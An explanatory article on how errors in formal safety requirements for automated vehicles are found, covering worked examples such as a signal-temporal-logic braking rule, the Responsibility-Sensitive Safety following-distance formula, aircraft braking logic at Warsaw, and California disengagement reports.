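# How errors in formal safety requirements for autonomous systems are found after deployment

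## What a formal safety requirement is and how it can be wrong

Autonomous cars, robots and drones choose their own movements. Their engineers write rules for them in advance, such as stopping at a red light, keeping a certain gap or staying below a certain height. A formal requirement is a rule precise enough to check by calculation or proof, which "Drive carefully" is not. "Keep at least 1.5 m from a cyclist while overtaking" becomes a formal requirement once somebody has settled which points on the car and the bicycle to measure between.

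A machine can meet its formal requirements and still injure someone. Sometimes the cause is a requirement error, a fault that lets a system meet a requirement and still cause the harm the requirement was meant to prevent. Testing before release tends to miss these errors because a test or proof checks the machine against the requirement, not the requirement itself. Some are found only after deployment, in crash investigations, recalls and road-test logs. Companies rarely publish their internal requirements, so outsiders usually have to infer the error from what a vehicle did or what its maker later told a regulator.

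Much of the public record concerns cars with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems, while at levels 0 to 2 a person remains responsible for the driving and must supervise constantly (Selvaraj, 2022, *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*).

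### From safety goal to running software

Car makers that follow ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, start by listing the hazardous events a malfunction could cause. Their engineers rate each event by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well someone could still avoid the harm. The last rating is based on a human driver who can react, which a driverless car does not have. The engineers then derive safety goals from the ratings. They break each goal into requirements that leave the implementation open, then into technical requirements that specify it, and programmers turn those into code.

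Selvaraj, who did this research at the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact, followed two requirements down the chain. One, for the software module that manages lane changes, required every change to go to the side the car had indicated. Two verification tools each returned a counterexample, a run of the software model that broke the rule. Reviews and simulation then confirmed a bug in the code, so the error was in the program rather than the requirement.

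Formal verification means proving or disproving that a mathematical model of a system meets a formal requirement. A test drive samples a few runs, whereas a proof covers every run of the model. Some tools get there by enumerating all the states the model can reach, others by logical deduction. In the second kind a typical theorem has the form

$$\textit{init} \rightarrow [\alpha]\,\textit{guarantee}$$

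which reads: if the starting conditions *init* hold, then every completed run of the program α ends in a state where *guarantee* holds. People choose all three parts. The theorem says nothing about whether α resembles the real car, whether the real car starts in *init*, or whether *guarantee* is worth having.

Selvaraj's other requirement was that the car's decision software always output a safe acceleration, so that the car would not hit anything in front. To define "safe" in numbers, Selvaraj used a critical position and a critical speed: at or beyond that position, the car must never exceed that speed. A theorem prover confirmed that the controller obeys this rule. As Selvaraj notes, the claim that obeying the rule prevents a collision was assumed rather than proved. Each step from a higher-level requirement to a lower-level one relies on a similar assumption, which a proof at the lower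 level does not check.

ISO 26262 gives little help with errors in the requirements themselves. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour, and malfunctioning behaviour as failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that this implicitly treats a perfect implementation of the design intent as safe. That assumption fails when a requirement is wrong. A companion standard, ISO 21448, does allow for incomplete specifications, which it classes as a form of "functional insufficiency".

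### What a proof has to assume about the world

Two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, worked out in the 1990s what an argument about a machine in the real world must contain. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate three kinds of statement. A requirement R is a condition that people want to hold in the world. Environment assumptions E are what the argument takes for granted about the world, whatever the machine does. A specification S describes the machine's own behaviour, using only signals it receives and actions it controls. The engineer's task is to find an S such that

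$$E, S \vdash R$$

that is, such that the requirement follows from the assumptions and the specification together. S alone seldom suffices, because people care about things the machine neither senses nor controls. Zave has since put the point more strongly: for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". (Car makers use the word "requirement" for both R and S, and a formal requirement may be either.)

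Jackson and Zave's worked example is a turnstile at a zoo. The requirement, R, is that entries never exceed payments. The controller can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect entries or make anyone insert a coin. They therefore restate the rule as "pushes must never exceed coins". To show that this satisfies R, they need two facts about the turnstile: nobody enters without pushing first, and nobody can push a locked barrier. A hydraulic damper guarantees at least 760 milliseconds between pushes, so the specification gives the controller up to 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier after the last paid push.

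Now suppose the damper wears out and the next visitor can push after 500 milliseconds. A controller that locks at 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, and the derivation is still valid, but people get in without paying.

Something similar happened to a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a shifting wind on 14 September 1993. Its braking logic let the ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift after landing) extend only if both main landing-gear struts were compressed by a load of at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both sides turned faster than 72 knots. The engine reversers needed both struts compressed. According to the official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online in transcription, the right gear touched down 770 m along the runway and the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then the spoilers and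 reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests that the designers may have relied on a false premise, namely that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Tyres that skim over standing water break it. The accident report puts more weight on the struts, since the pilots had banked against a crosswind and came down on one leg. On either reading the logic worked as specified. It was hardly the only cause, though: the crew touched down at about 151 knots instead of 130, with a tailwind, and the report faults them for trying to brake when they should have climbed away for another approach.

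Assumptions can also make an unsafe controller pass as safe. Selvaraj describes a controller that never brakes but passes because the obstacles in the model always move out of its way. In other faulty models, the assumptions rule out every situation in which the controller would need to act. In the extreme case, they rule out every run, which makes any statement about "all runs" true.

In their review *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues hold that a proof covers the real car only if the model includes every source of uncertainty: what other road users will do next, sensor noise, objects the software has misclassified, and people hidden behind a parked van. Many of the studies they review handle only one of these.

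### Operating limits, safe stops and remote help

For a driverless car, much of E is defined by the operational design domain (ODD): the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is approved to operate. A developer might restrict its cars to one mapped district, below a certain speed, with no snow. The safety argument applies only within those limits, so they have to be enforced. In older fields a person did this, as when a pilot declines to fly into extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that without a human driver, the vehicle itself must by default refuse a trip outside its domain, and must also respond acceptably if conditions unexpectedly move outside the domain during a trip, such as when fog appears.

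A vehicle that cannot or should not go on usually tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, normally a stop. A stuck vehicle can also request remote assistance. A person elsewhere looks at the situation and gives advice, for example that it is all right to pass a badly parked lorry.

Both devices introduce their own assumptions. A stop is low-risk only if nobody urgently needs the road space. In San Francisco, emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen, who give these figures, add that no case definitively led to an injury, though delaying a fire crew is itself a risk. Remote assistance needs a data link. Groups of robotaxis have repeatedly become stranded, in one case after a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile network.

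### A rule that rewards a collision

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating how measured quantities such as speed and distance must behave over time. Mehdipour and colleagues found it to be the preferred logic for formal traffic rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, gives the standard definition, in which the smallest formulas state that some function of the measured signals is at least zero. Larger formulas join these with "not", "and" and "until", and two more operators are defined using "until". $F_{[0,3]}\,\varphi$ means that the formula φ holds at some moment in the next three seconds, and $G\,\varphi$ means that φ holds at every moment.

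Take this rule: whenever a pedestrian is within 20 m ahead, speed must fall below 1 m/s within 3 s. With *d* for the distance to the pedestrian in metres and *v* for the speed in metres per second, it becomes

$$G\big(d \le 20 \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,3]}\,(v < 1)\big)$$

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a pedestrian appears 20 m ahead. It brakes at once, at a steady 7 m/s². Its speed drops below 1 m/s after 2.7 s and reaches zero after 20/7 ≈ 2.9 s, so it formally meets the rule. But the car needs 20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 28.6 m to stop, so it hits the standing pedestrian after 1.3 s at √(20² − 2 × 7 × 20) ≈ 11 m/s, or about 39 km/h.

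STL can also measure by how much a recorded run satisfies or violates a formula. This measure, called robustness, is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) gives the robustness of "*f* is at least *c*" as *f* − *c*. "Not" flips the sign, "and" and "always" take the smallest of the values they combine, and "or" and "eventually" take the largest.

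The robustness of *v* < 1 is 1 − *v*. In the braking run, calculated as though the pedestrian did not obstruct the car, its largest value within the three seconds is 1 − 0 = 1, when the car has stopped. "If P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so the robustness of the whole implication is the larger of *d* − 20 and 1. When the pedestrian appears, *d* − 20 is 0, so the robustness is 1. At every later moment *d* − 20 is negative and the car has stopped or soon will, so the value stays at 1, and the robustness of the whole run is +1. Since a braking car's speed cannot fall below zero, no run can have a higher robustness while a pedestrian is within 20 m.

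The rule was meant to ensure that the car never reaches the pedestrian, or $G\,(d > 0)$. Measured against that requirement, the same run has a robustness of −8.6, because the distance shrinks from 20 m to 20 − 28.6 = −8.6 m. The brakes and sensors worked correctly in both calculations. The error is the 20 m threshold, which is too short for speeds above √(2 × 7 × 20) ≈ 16.7 m/s (60 km/h). At 20 m/s the rule would have to take effect at 28.6 m or more, plus the distance covered during any delay before the brakes engage. Because no fixed distance is right for every speed, safe-distance formulas make the gap depend on the vehicles' speeds.

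High robustness thus means only that the system satisfies the written rule by a wide margin. Some controllers in the review by Mehdipour and colleagues choose their actions to maximise robustness. Under the 20 m rule, braking earlier would not raise such a controller's score in this run. Robustness also has other weaknesses. Here it compares metres with metres per second, and *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) points out that an inaccurate value for one basic comparison spreads through the entire formula.

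### Kinds of requirement error

Wrong thresholds like this one turn up in practice. Koopman and Widen cite a US recall of a driving automation system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The software worked as designed but broke traffic law. Many thresholds are also not derived from a formula. Mehdipour and colleagues note that it is not obvious which combinations of distance and approach speed would look dangerous to a pedestrian, but the engineer still has to choose a number.

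A requirement can also leave out a case. "When in doubt, stop" has no clause for a fire engine that needs to get past. The San Francisco incidents fit that description, but this is inferred from the vehicles' behaviour, and the companies may have written such a clause and failed to implement it.

Rules that are reasonable individually can conflict on the road, and a priority order determines which one the system obeys. Mehdipour and colleagues give an example in which clearance to pedestrians ranks above staying in lane, which ranks above the speed limit. If the first two were swapped, the car would stay in its lane even when that meant hitting a pedestrian it could have steered around. Even with a correct ranking, if the software recognises parked vehicles more reliably than it recognises pedestrians, it is unclear how the ranking should apply when it seems to detect both.

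The earlier example of the worn damper involved a false assumption about the environment. In driving, some published proofs assume that the car in front moves at constant speed, and Mehdipour and colleagues note that these proofs would not necessarily establish safety among human drivers.

The last kind of error occurs when a requirement relies on a measurement that doesn't always match the condition it stands for. Van Lamsweerde describes an electronic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. No sensor can detect that intention, so the designers use engine speed, which rises when the driver presses the accelerator. But the air conditioner also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake can release when nobody intends to move. Engineers could add an exception for the air conditioner, or replace the engine speed condition with a button for the driver.

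These kinds overlap because every stand-in assumes something about the environment, namely that the measured quantity changes with the real one. The Warsaw braking logic, for example, fits either kind. The distinction is still useful because the repairs differ. Engineers fix a bad stand-in by measuring something else, whereas with a false assumption about traffic or weather they can also narrow the operational design domain until the assumption holds.

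### Telling a requirement error from a bug

Harm results from a requirement error, rather than a perception failure or coding bug, if a system that met the requirement perfectly would still have caused it. The 20 m rule meets this test. The lane-change bug does not, because a program that obeyed the lane-change rule would have gone to the indicated side. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed a long articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its rear half and drove into it. That crash was a perception and tracking failure, because a car that kept any sensible required distance from the whole bus would not have hit it.

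A crash looks the same from outside whether the requirement was wrong or the system failed to meet it, so telling the two apart requires the text of the requirement. One robotaxi entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was crossing on red with its siren and lights on. If the developer's rules required yielding to emergency vehicles, then detection, prediction or control failed. If they only allowed the car to proceed on green, they were missing a case for emergency vehicles.

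Whether a failure counts as a requirement error also depends on which requirement it is judged against, so a claim of requirement error has to name the requirement. The car in the STL example complied with the 20 m rule but violated "never hit a pedestrian", and judged against that broader requirement, the 20 m rule looks like a design mistake. Similarly, a perception failure can be traced to an error in the requirement for the perception software. Mehdipour and colleagues quote a formal requirement that if object recognition software classes an object as a cyclist with probability above 0.7, it must keep that class with probability above 0.6 over the next five frames. A recogniser could meet this requirement and still miss a cyclist, because the requirement applies only once the software has classed the object as one.

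Some requirements are impossible for any system to meet, and then the question has no clear answer. In Jackson and Zave's zoo example, "anyone who has paid can enter" is impossible to implement if read strictly, because a police cordon might be in the way. "Never hit a pedestrian" is similarly impossible, because a pedestrian might step out three metres in front of a moving car.

Learned components are the hardest case because often nobody has written down what they must do in each situation. A neural network that labels objects or plans a path learns from examples instead. One could treat its training objective as its requirement. If that objective was to imitate recorded human drivers, a perfect imitator would repeat their mistakes, and the resulting crashes would count as requirement errors. If the requirement is instead the rule for the whole vehicle, the same crashes count as failures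 to meet it. The facts of the crash do not determine which of the two requirements to use.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by putting written limits around the network. In Selvaraj's models, the ordinary controller, learned or otherwise, may output any acceleration between two fixed bounds, and the proof concerns a separate safety controller that steps in when necessary. The test can then be applied to a written requirement, though it doesn't assess the network inside. Requirement mining can supply formal requirements afterwards by inferring them from recorded or simulated behaviour. These describe how the system or its teachers behaved, and someone still has to judge whether they should have behaved that way.

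## What the proof of a safe following distance leaves out

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known published formal requirement for driving. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, released it in 2017 with its formulas and proofs, so outsiders can search it for errors, which they can't do with a company's internal requirements.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted a proof of safety because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. They put the human record at about one fatality per million hours of driving and aimed for a rate a thousand times lower. Showing that statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. Their goal was a car that never *causes* a collision, rather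 than one that is never in a collision, since a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it. They based this goal on the duty of care in tort law and turned it into five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where the view is blocked, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. Most of the later scrutiny concerns the first rule.

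### The formula, term by term

Two cars drive in the same direction in one lane. In the worst case, the leader brakes as hard as it can while the follower is accelerating, and the follower takes a moment to react. The gap must be long enough that the follower can still stop behind the leader.

Let the follower's speed be $v_r$ and the leader's $v_f$. The follower accelerates at no more than $a_{\max}$ during its response time ρ, then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. The leader brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$.

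During the response time the follower covers $v_r\rho$ at its initial speed. Accelerating adds up to $\tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2$ and leaves the car at a speed of $v_r + \rho a_{\max}$. A car that brakes steadily at $b$ from speed $v$ stops within $v^2/2b$, which gives the follower's braking distance. The leader also rolls on before it stops, and that stretch of road is available to the follower, so its length comes off the total:

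$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The table gives each term in metres for two values of the follower's braking. Both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, acceleration is at most 3 m/s², and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² or less.

| Term | Follower brakes at 4 m/s² | Follower brakes at 3 m/s² |
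|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 15 | 15 |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Follower's braking distance | 124.03 | 165.375 |
| Leader's braking distance | −56.25 | −56.25 |
| Minimum gap | 83.16 | 124.50 |

For comparison, the familiar two-second rule gives 60 m at this speed.

### What the proof establishes

The rule has to cover more than keeping a distance, because the leader may slow down and shorten the gap. When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous and prescribe a "proper response". For the first ρ seconds, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than $a_{\max}$. It must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again, and it must not set off while the gap is still too short. If several cars are nearby, the follower works out the limit for each one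 separately and obeys the strictest.

The proof uses induction over the dangerous episodes of a drive. A collision can happen only after the situation has become dangerous. Each episode starts from a gap that leaves just enough room to stop, so a following vehicle that responds properly ends the episode without a collision, either at a safe distance or at a standstill. The same reasoning then applies to the next episode.

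*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) separates the safety claim into two parts. The first is a conditional safety lemma, which states that if all vehicles comply with the RSS rules, there is no collision. The second is the unproved assumption that they do comply. In Jackson and Zave's terms, this assumption belongs to E, as does the limit on the leader's braking. The 2017 paper states that if the leader brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, the induction fails and the cars may collide. Setting $b_{\max}$ to infinity would remove the assumption about braking, but the follower would then have to allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, which requires a gap of 139 m in the worked example.

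RSS also assigns blame to whichever vehicle departed from its proper response. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, notes that this appeals to manufacturers, who want to know where their liability ends. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS would hold a vehicle responsible even if its departure from the proper response helped other road users.

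### A sound proof and an unsafe car

Suppose the follower keeps the 83 m gap calculated for braking at 4 m/s², but can actually brake at only 3 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the stationary leader at 15.75 m/s, or about 57 km/h. The proof is still sound, because it applies only to cars that brake at 4 m/s² or more.

Under the distance rule alone, this is a requirement error. The car kept the prescribed gap, but the gap was too short because one number used to calculate it was wrong. The car did fail to comply with RSS as a whole, because the proper response required harder braking than it could deliver. Either way, the engineers must choose a $b_{\min}$ that the car can always reach, or keep the car off roads where it cannot.

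*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) used the mechanics of braking to show that this is harder than it sounds. Intel, Mobileye's owner, funded the work and employed one of its three authors. Overheated or wet brakes, worn tread and cold tyres all reduce how hard the follower can brake. So does a downhill slope, because gravity pulls the car forward as it brakes. A car whose grip allows it to brake at 4 m/s² on level ground can brake at almost exactly 3 m/s² on a slope that drops one metre in ten. If the leader has already reached level ground, this is the case in the table's right-hand column. If both cars are on the slope, the leader also brakes less well, and the follower needs about 116 m.

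Curves also reduce the grip available for braking, because cornering and braking use the same friction. The two forces add as vectors, so a car with grip for 5 m/s² that needs 4 m/s² to hold a bend has only √(25 − 16) = 3 m/s² left for braking. Friction can also differ between two cars on the same stretch of road. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car braking on a cleared wheel track in snow while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

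Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum gap at 25 m/s for 42 combinations of braking ability. The results range from 1.4 m to 727 m, and the gap is about 40 m when both cars have good brakes. A single worst-case figure would not work, because nobody would accept a car that stays 700 m back on a dry summer road. They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as "flat and dry" or "possible ice on a hill", and proving a distance for each. Each proof holds inside its region, but they acknowledge that the car may not correctly recognise which region it is in.

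These findings reveal hidden assumptions about the physical world. The 2017 paper mentions that the parameters could differ on wet roads, ice and snow. But its formula has no term for slope, curvature or friction, so whoever picks $b_{\min}$ has to account for all three.

### A condition missing from the lemma

Koopman and colleagues also found a fault in the lemma. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the follower has better brakes, the calculation can put it ahead of the leader partway through braking and behind the leader again at the end, which on a real road would be a crash.

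If the two braking figures in the worked example are swapped, the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at no more than 4 m/s². The formula's sum is then negative, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the follower gains 2.4 m on the leader before their speeds match, so the vehicles collide if they start less than 2.4 m apart.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had excluded this case, but only in the middle of the proof, where they take $b_{\min}$ to be smaller than $b_{\max}$. The definition and the lemma omit this condition, so the lemma is false as printed. The error came from the hidden assumption, not from faulty algebra, and at equal speeds it amounts to only a few metres. But in the same paper they suggest a larger $b_{\min}$ for robotic cars, which can brake better than a typical human driver, and this brings the rule closer to the excluded case. Koopman and colleagues published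 a corrected formula that adds a check on the closest approach during braking.

Later proofs state the condition explicitly. Hasuo reworked the argument by listing the ways in which the two cars' speeds can compare over time, and calls the ordering of the braking rates crucial to it. He found no further error in the following-distance rule. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) provide stronger evidence in *Slow Down, Move Over*, because a computer checked the steps of their proof. They modelled the two cars in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, with the ordering as a precondition. They proved that the distance is safe and minimal, meaning that with any shorter gap, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. They report no error in RSS. Their model leaves out sideways movement and also tyre friction, which would have made the equations of motion much harder to reason about.

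Even when a proof is machine-checked, readers still need to check the formulas printed in the paper. The printed distance formula is missing the ρ² in its acceleration term. This is presumably a misprint, because the printed formula gives a distance that is too short for response times above one second and longer than necessary for those below it, and the two theorems could not both hold.

### Situations without a rule

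An RSS rule covers one driving scenario, so someone has to write and prove a new rule for each other one. Hasuo counts this among the method's main difficulties because the number of scenarios is huge. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a related criticism, that Mobileye expressed the original five rules in equations of motion but not in a formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences.

Intersections are a known missing scenario. Karimi and Duggirala found in 2022 that the autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator, behaved dangerously at an intersection even when guarded by a software library that implements some of the RSS rules. Haydon and colleagues trace this to the rule in use, which was essentially the one for following a car along a one-way road and is correct there, but was not written for intersections.

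Haydon and colleagues then derived a rule for a car that turns across oncoming traffic and brakes as hard as it can if trouble arises. They ran 23,328 simulations from 2,916 starting situations. None of the 2,296 situations that met the rule's condition led to a collision. Of the 620 that failed it, 558 led to a collision in at least one run, so the rule raised few false alarms. But the simulator used the same simple picture of two cars on fixed paths as the proof, so their agreement was to be expected. Both also assume that the oncoming car brakes once it detects the turning car in its way, with the same response time as the turning car. The response time in the simulations was 0.3 s, which is very quick for a human driver.

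Every RSS rule also assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. In the worked example, overestimating the leader's speed by 1 m/s shortens the calculated gap by nearly 4 m. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that no formula helps if the software misses the car ahead altogether. The distance proof depends on correct measurements, an assumption the 2017 paper makes openly by handling sensing errors in a separate statistical model.

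### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters. In the meantime, researchers have fitted them to recorded human driving. From a study of drivers in everyday traffic, Xu, Wang and Wu, cited by Hasuo, obtained a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. At 30 m/s, those values give a gap of 70 m. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for forecasting how other road users will move, uses a response time of 0.8 s on highways. With that response time and Xu, Wang and Wu's other values, the gap increases to 93 m.

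*SafeCast* also infers acceleration and braking limits from each road user's recorded path instead of fixing them in advance. This makes sense for a forecast but would be risky in a safety rule, because $b_{\max}$ has to cover the hardest braking the leader might do. Ordinary traffic contains few emergency stops, so a limit inferred from it will tend to be too low, which makes the calculated gap too short.

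IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering body IEEE in 2022, addresses the choice of assumptions by listing, scenario by scenario, what a safety model must assume about other road users. When one car follows another, the model must assume a maximum deceleration for the car in front. The overview that IEEE (2022) presented shortly before publication shows the limits as symbols without values. An assumption has to be "reasonably foreseeable", defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". That definition allows a wide range of values. IEEE's accompanying literature review lists average walking speeds of about 1.5 m/s for pedestrians, but also a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, roughly the top speed of a world-class sprinter.

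At the time, IEEE could find only two such assumptions in regulation. A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule lets developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Two makers could both follow the standard even if one assumes that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s² and the other builds a car that can brake at 10 m/s². In the worked example, the first maker's car follows the second's 11 m too closely and, in the worst case, hits it at about 34 km/h. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes more generally that IEEE 2846 does not guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe around each other. The standard also prescribes neither a conformity test nor how the automated car itself should behave.

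IEEE excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and disclaims any guarantee of overall safety. IEEE (2024) later issued a recommended practice on finding and validating values for the assumptions, and a 2025 amendment added lane changes and more types of road user. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived limits for four of the scenarios from recorded traffic and left intersections, roundabouts and hidden road users for later work.

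### The case for explicit assumptions

Defenders of RSS accept that the parameters are assumptions. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes choosing their values as the way a society balances safety against usefulness, since a car prepared for every physically possible event would be safe but nearly useless. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues argue in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) that a proof records every assumption and every step, so that other people can scrutinise both.

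The history of the following-distance rule mostly supports the reply. Within about two years of publication, outsiders had found the condition missing from the lemma and listed many ways $b_{\min}$ could be wrong, without needing a crash to reveal these problems. But the reply overstates how explicit the original was, since the original gave the ordering of the braking rates only inside the proof and never mentioned slope.

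Researchers found all of these faults through analysis or simulation, not in deployed vehicles. Mobileye was running RSS in its test fleet by 2019, but Koopman and colleagues used equations and a computer model rather than fleet records. The calibration studies used data from real roads, but the data cover human drivers rather than automated cars following the rule. It is therefore still unknown how often the assumptions fail in service.

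Making an assumption explicit also allows a car to monitor it while driving. Eberhart and colleagues built a controller for pulling over to a chosen spot on the hard shoulder. Its main rule assumes that the surrounding cars hold a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the controller switches to the ordinary following-distance rule, which may mean missing the spot but still avoids a collision. This works because the car can observe the speed of the cars around it. Measuring its own maximum braking would require braking hard, and Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car may have to do this from time to time.

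## Disengagement reports from road testing

During most road tests, a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when something looks wrong. A disengagement occurs when either the driver or the system ends automated driving during a test. For more than a decade, California required companies to report their disengagements every year and published the results. The reports cover real traffic, including road users who behaved in ways not covered by the assumptions of any proof.

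### What companies had to report

Starting in 2014, California required every company with a Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permit to test automated cars on public roads to report disengagements. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, applied when the automated technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to switch it off and "take immediate manual control". The second condition matters more for finding requirement errors, because a car that follows a faulty requirement perfectly has not failed in any technical sense, but its driver may still have to take over.

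Each annual report gave every car's monthly mileage and, for each disengagement, the type of road, who or what had ended automated driving, and the cause in plain language. The cause was often described in a single line, and *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) reproduces several of these descriptions. One Nissan entry from 2016 records that a software module froze, and another that the car "didn't see the lead vehicle". A Waymo entry from the same year reads "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user". The Nissan entries at least point to a part of the system, whereas the Waymo entry mentions only the other road user's behavior and not how the car responded.

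### From a report to a requirement error

To learn more, engineers need the car's log. They replay it up to the takeover, then simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Google, whose car project later became Waymo, described this method in an early report. Electrek quotes the company as saying that its simulator predicts how the car and nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles would have moved. Google's drivers had taken over 69 times for safety reasons, and Fortune (2016) reported that the simulated car touched something in 13 of those cases. Google blamed its own software for ten of the contacts, two of them with traffic cones, and other drivers' recklessness for the other three.

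*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) argues that such simulations are more realistic than invented scenarios, because everything up to the takeover happened on the road and the simulator has to predict only the next few seconds. Those seconds depend on how other people react to the car, which *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists as a difficulty. Waymo can check its simulated brakes against the real ones on a closed course, but it has no such check for other people's reactions.

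Suppose a test car travelling at 10 m/s starts to brake at 5 m/s² for a shadow, and its safety driver overrides the braking. Another car is following 12 m behind at the same speed. In a simulation without the override, the test car brakes to a stop. If the simulated driver behind brakes equally hard after a reaction time of 1 s, the cars stop 2 m apart. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, they collide. Whether the disengagement counts as a prevented crash therefore depends on the reaction time assumed for the driver behind.

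Even a simulated crash or near miss does not show what went wrong. Suppose the simulated car passes a cyclist with a gap of 0.9 m when the requirement is 1.5 m. If the log has the cyclist in the right place, the planning software violated the requirement. If the log has the cyclist 0.7 m too far away, the car measured the gap as 1.6 m, and the error was in perception. But if the requirement was only 0.8 m, the car met it, and the requirement is too weak. Waymo uses its simulations to develop and test software changes, but the public reports contain neither the logs nor the requirements. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a given fix changed a requirement or the code that implements it.

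Occasionally a crash report contains enough detail to draw an inference. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype in Mountain View, California, that signalled a right turn, slowed and stopped. It then moved forward so that its software could assess the cross traffic before turning. The driver behind, who had also stopped, thought the prototype was starting its turn, drove forward and hit it from behind. The disengagement report listed the cause as a recklessly behaving road user.

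The crash may have been the result of a requirement error, although Banerjee and colleagues attribute it to perception software that did not work out the scene in time. Their own account supports the view that the car crept forward because its design required it to, and that the design made no allowance for how the driver behind would interpret the movement. If so, the crash could have happened even if the software had carried out the design perfectly. This is an inference from the filings, since Waymo has not published its rule for creeping. The car would have met a goal like that of RSS, never to *cause* a collision, because the driver behind was legally at fault.

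Another crash in Mountain View is harder to classify. A Waymo prototype was yielding to a pedestrian but had not stopped when its test driver took over as a precaution and braked. A car coming from behind hit it. Banerjee and colleagues give the logged cause as either a reckless road user or "incorrect behavior prediction". Nobody outside the company can tell without the simulation whether the prototype would have stopped safely on its own. If it would have, the takeover may have contributed to the crash.

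### Two attempts to sort the causes

Banerjee and colleagues analysed all the reports from September 2014 to November 2016. The reports came from twelve companies and covered 144 cars, 1,116,605 automated miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. Many were scans, so the researchers converted them to text by machine. They then built a dictionary of phrases associated with each type of fault, which they checked by hand, and gave each report entry the label it shared the most keywords with.

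They put about 44% of disengagements down to perception, 20% to planning and control, and 34% to computer hardware and software. The first two make up the paper's headline figure of 64% for machine learning. The shares varied widely between companies:

| Company | Perception (%) | Planning and control (%) | Computing system (%) | Unclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 50 | 38 | 12 | 0 |
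| Nissan | 50 | 36 | 14 | 0 |
| Volkswagen | 3 | 0 | 83 | 14 |
| Waymo | 53 | 10 | 36 | 0 |

The overall shares exclude Tesla's entries, almost all of which were too vague to classify. The paper presents these shares as covering all reported disengagements, but its breakdown by company also omits Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, which together filed almost two-thirds of the total.

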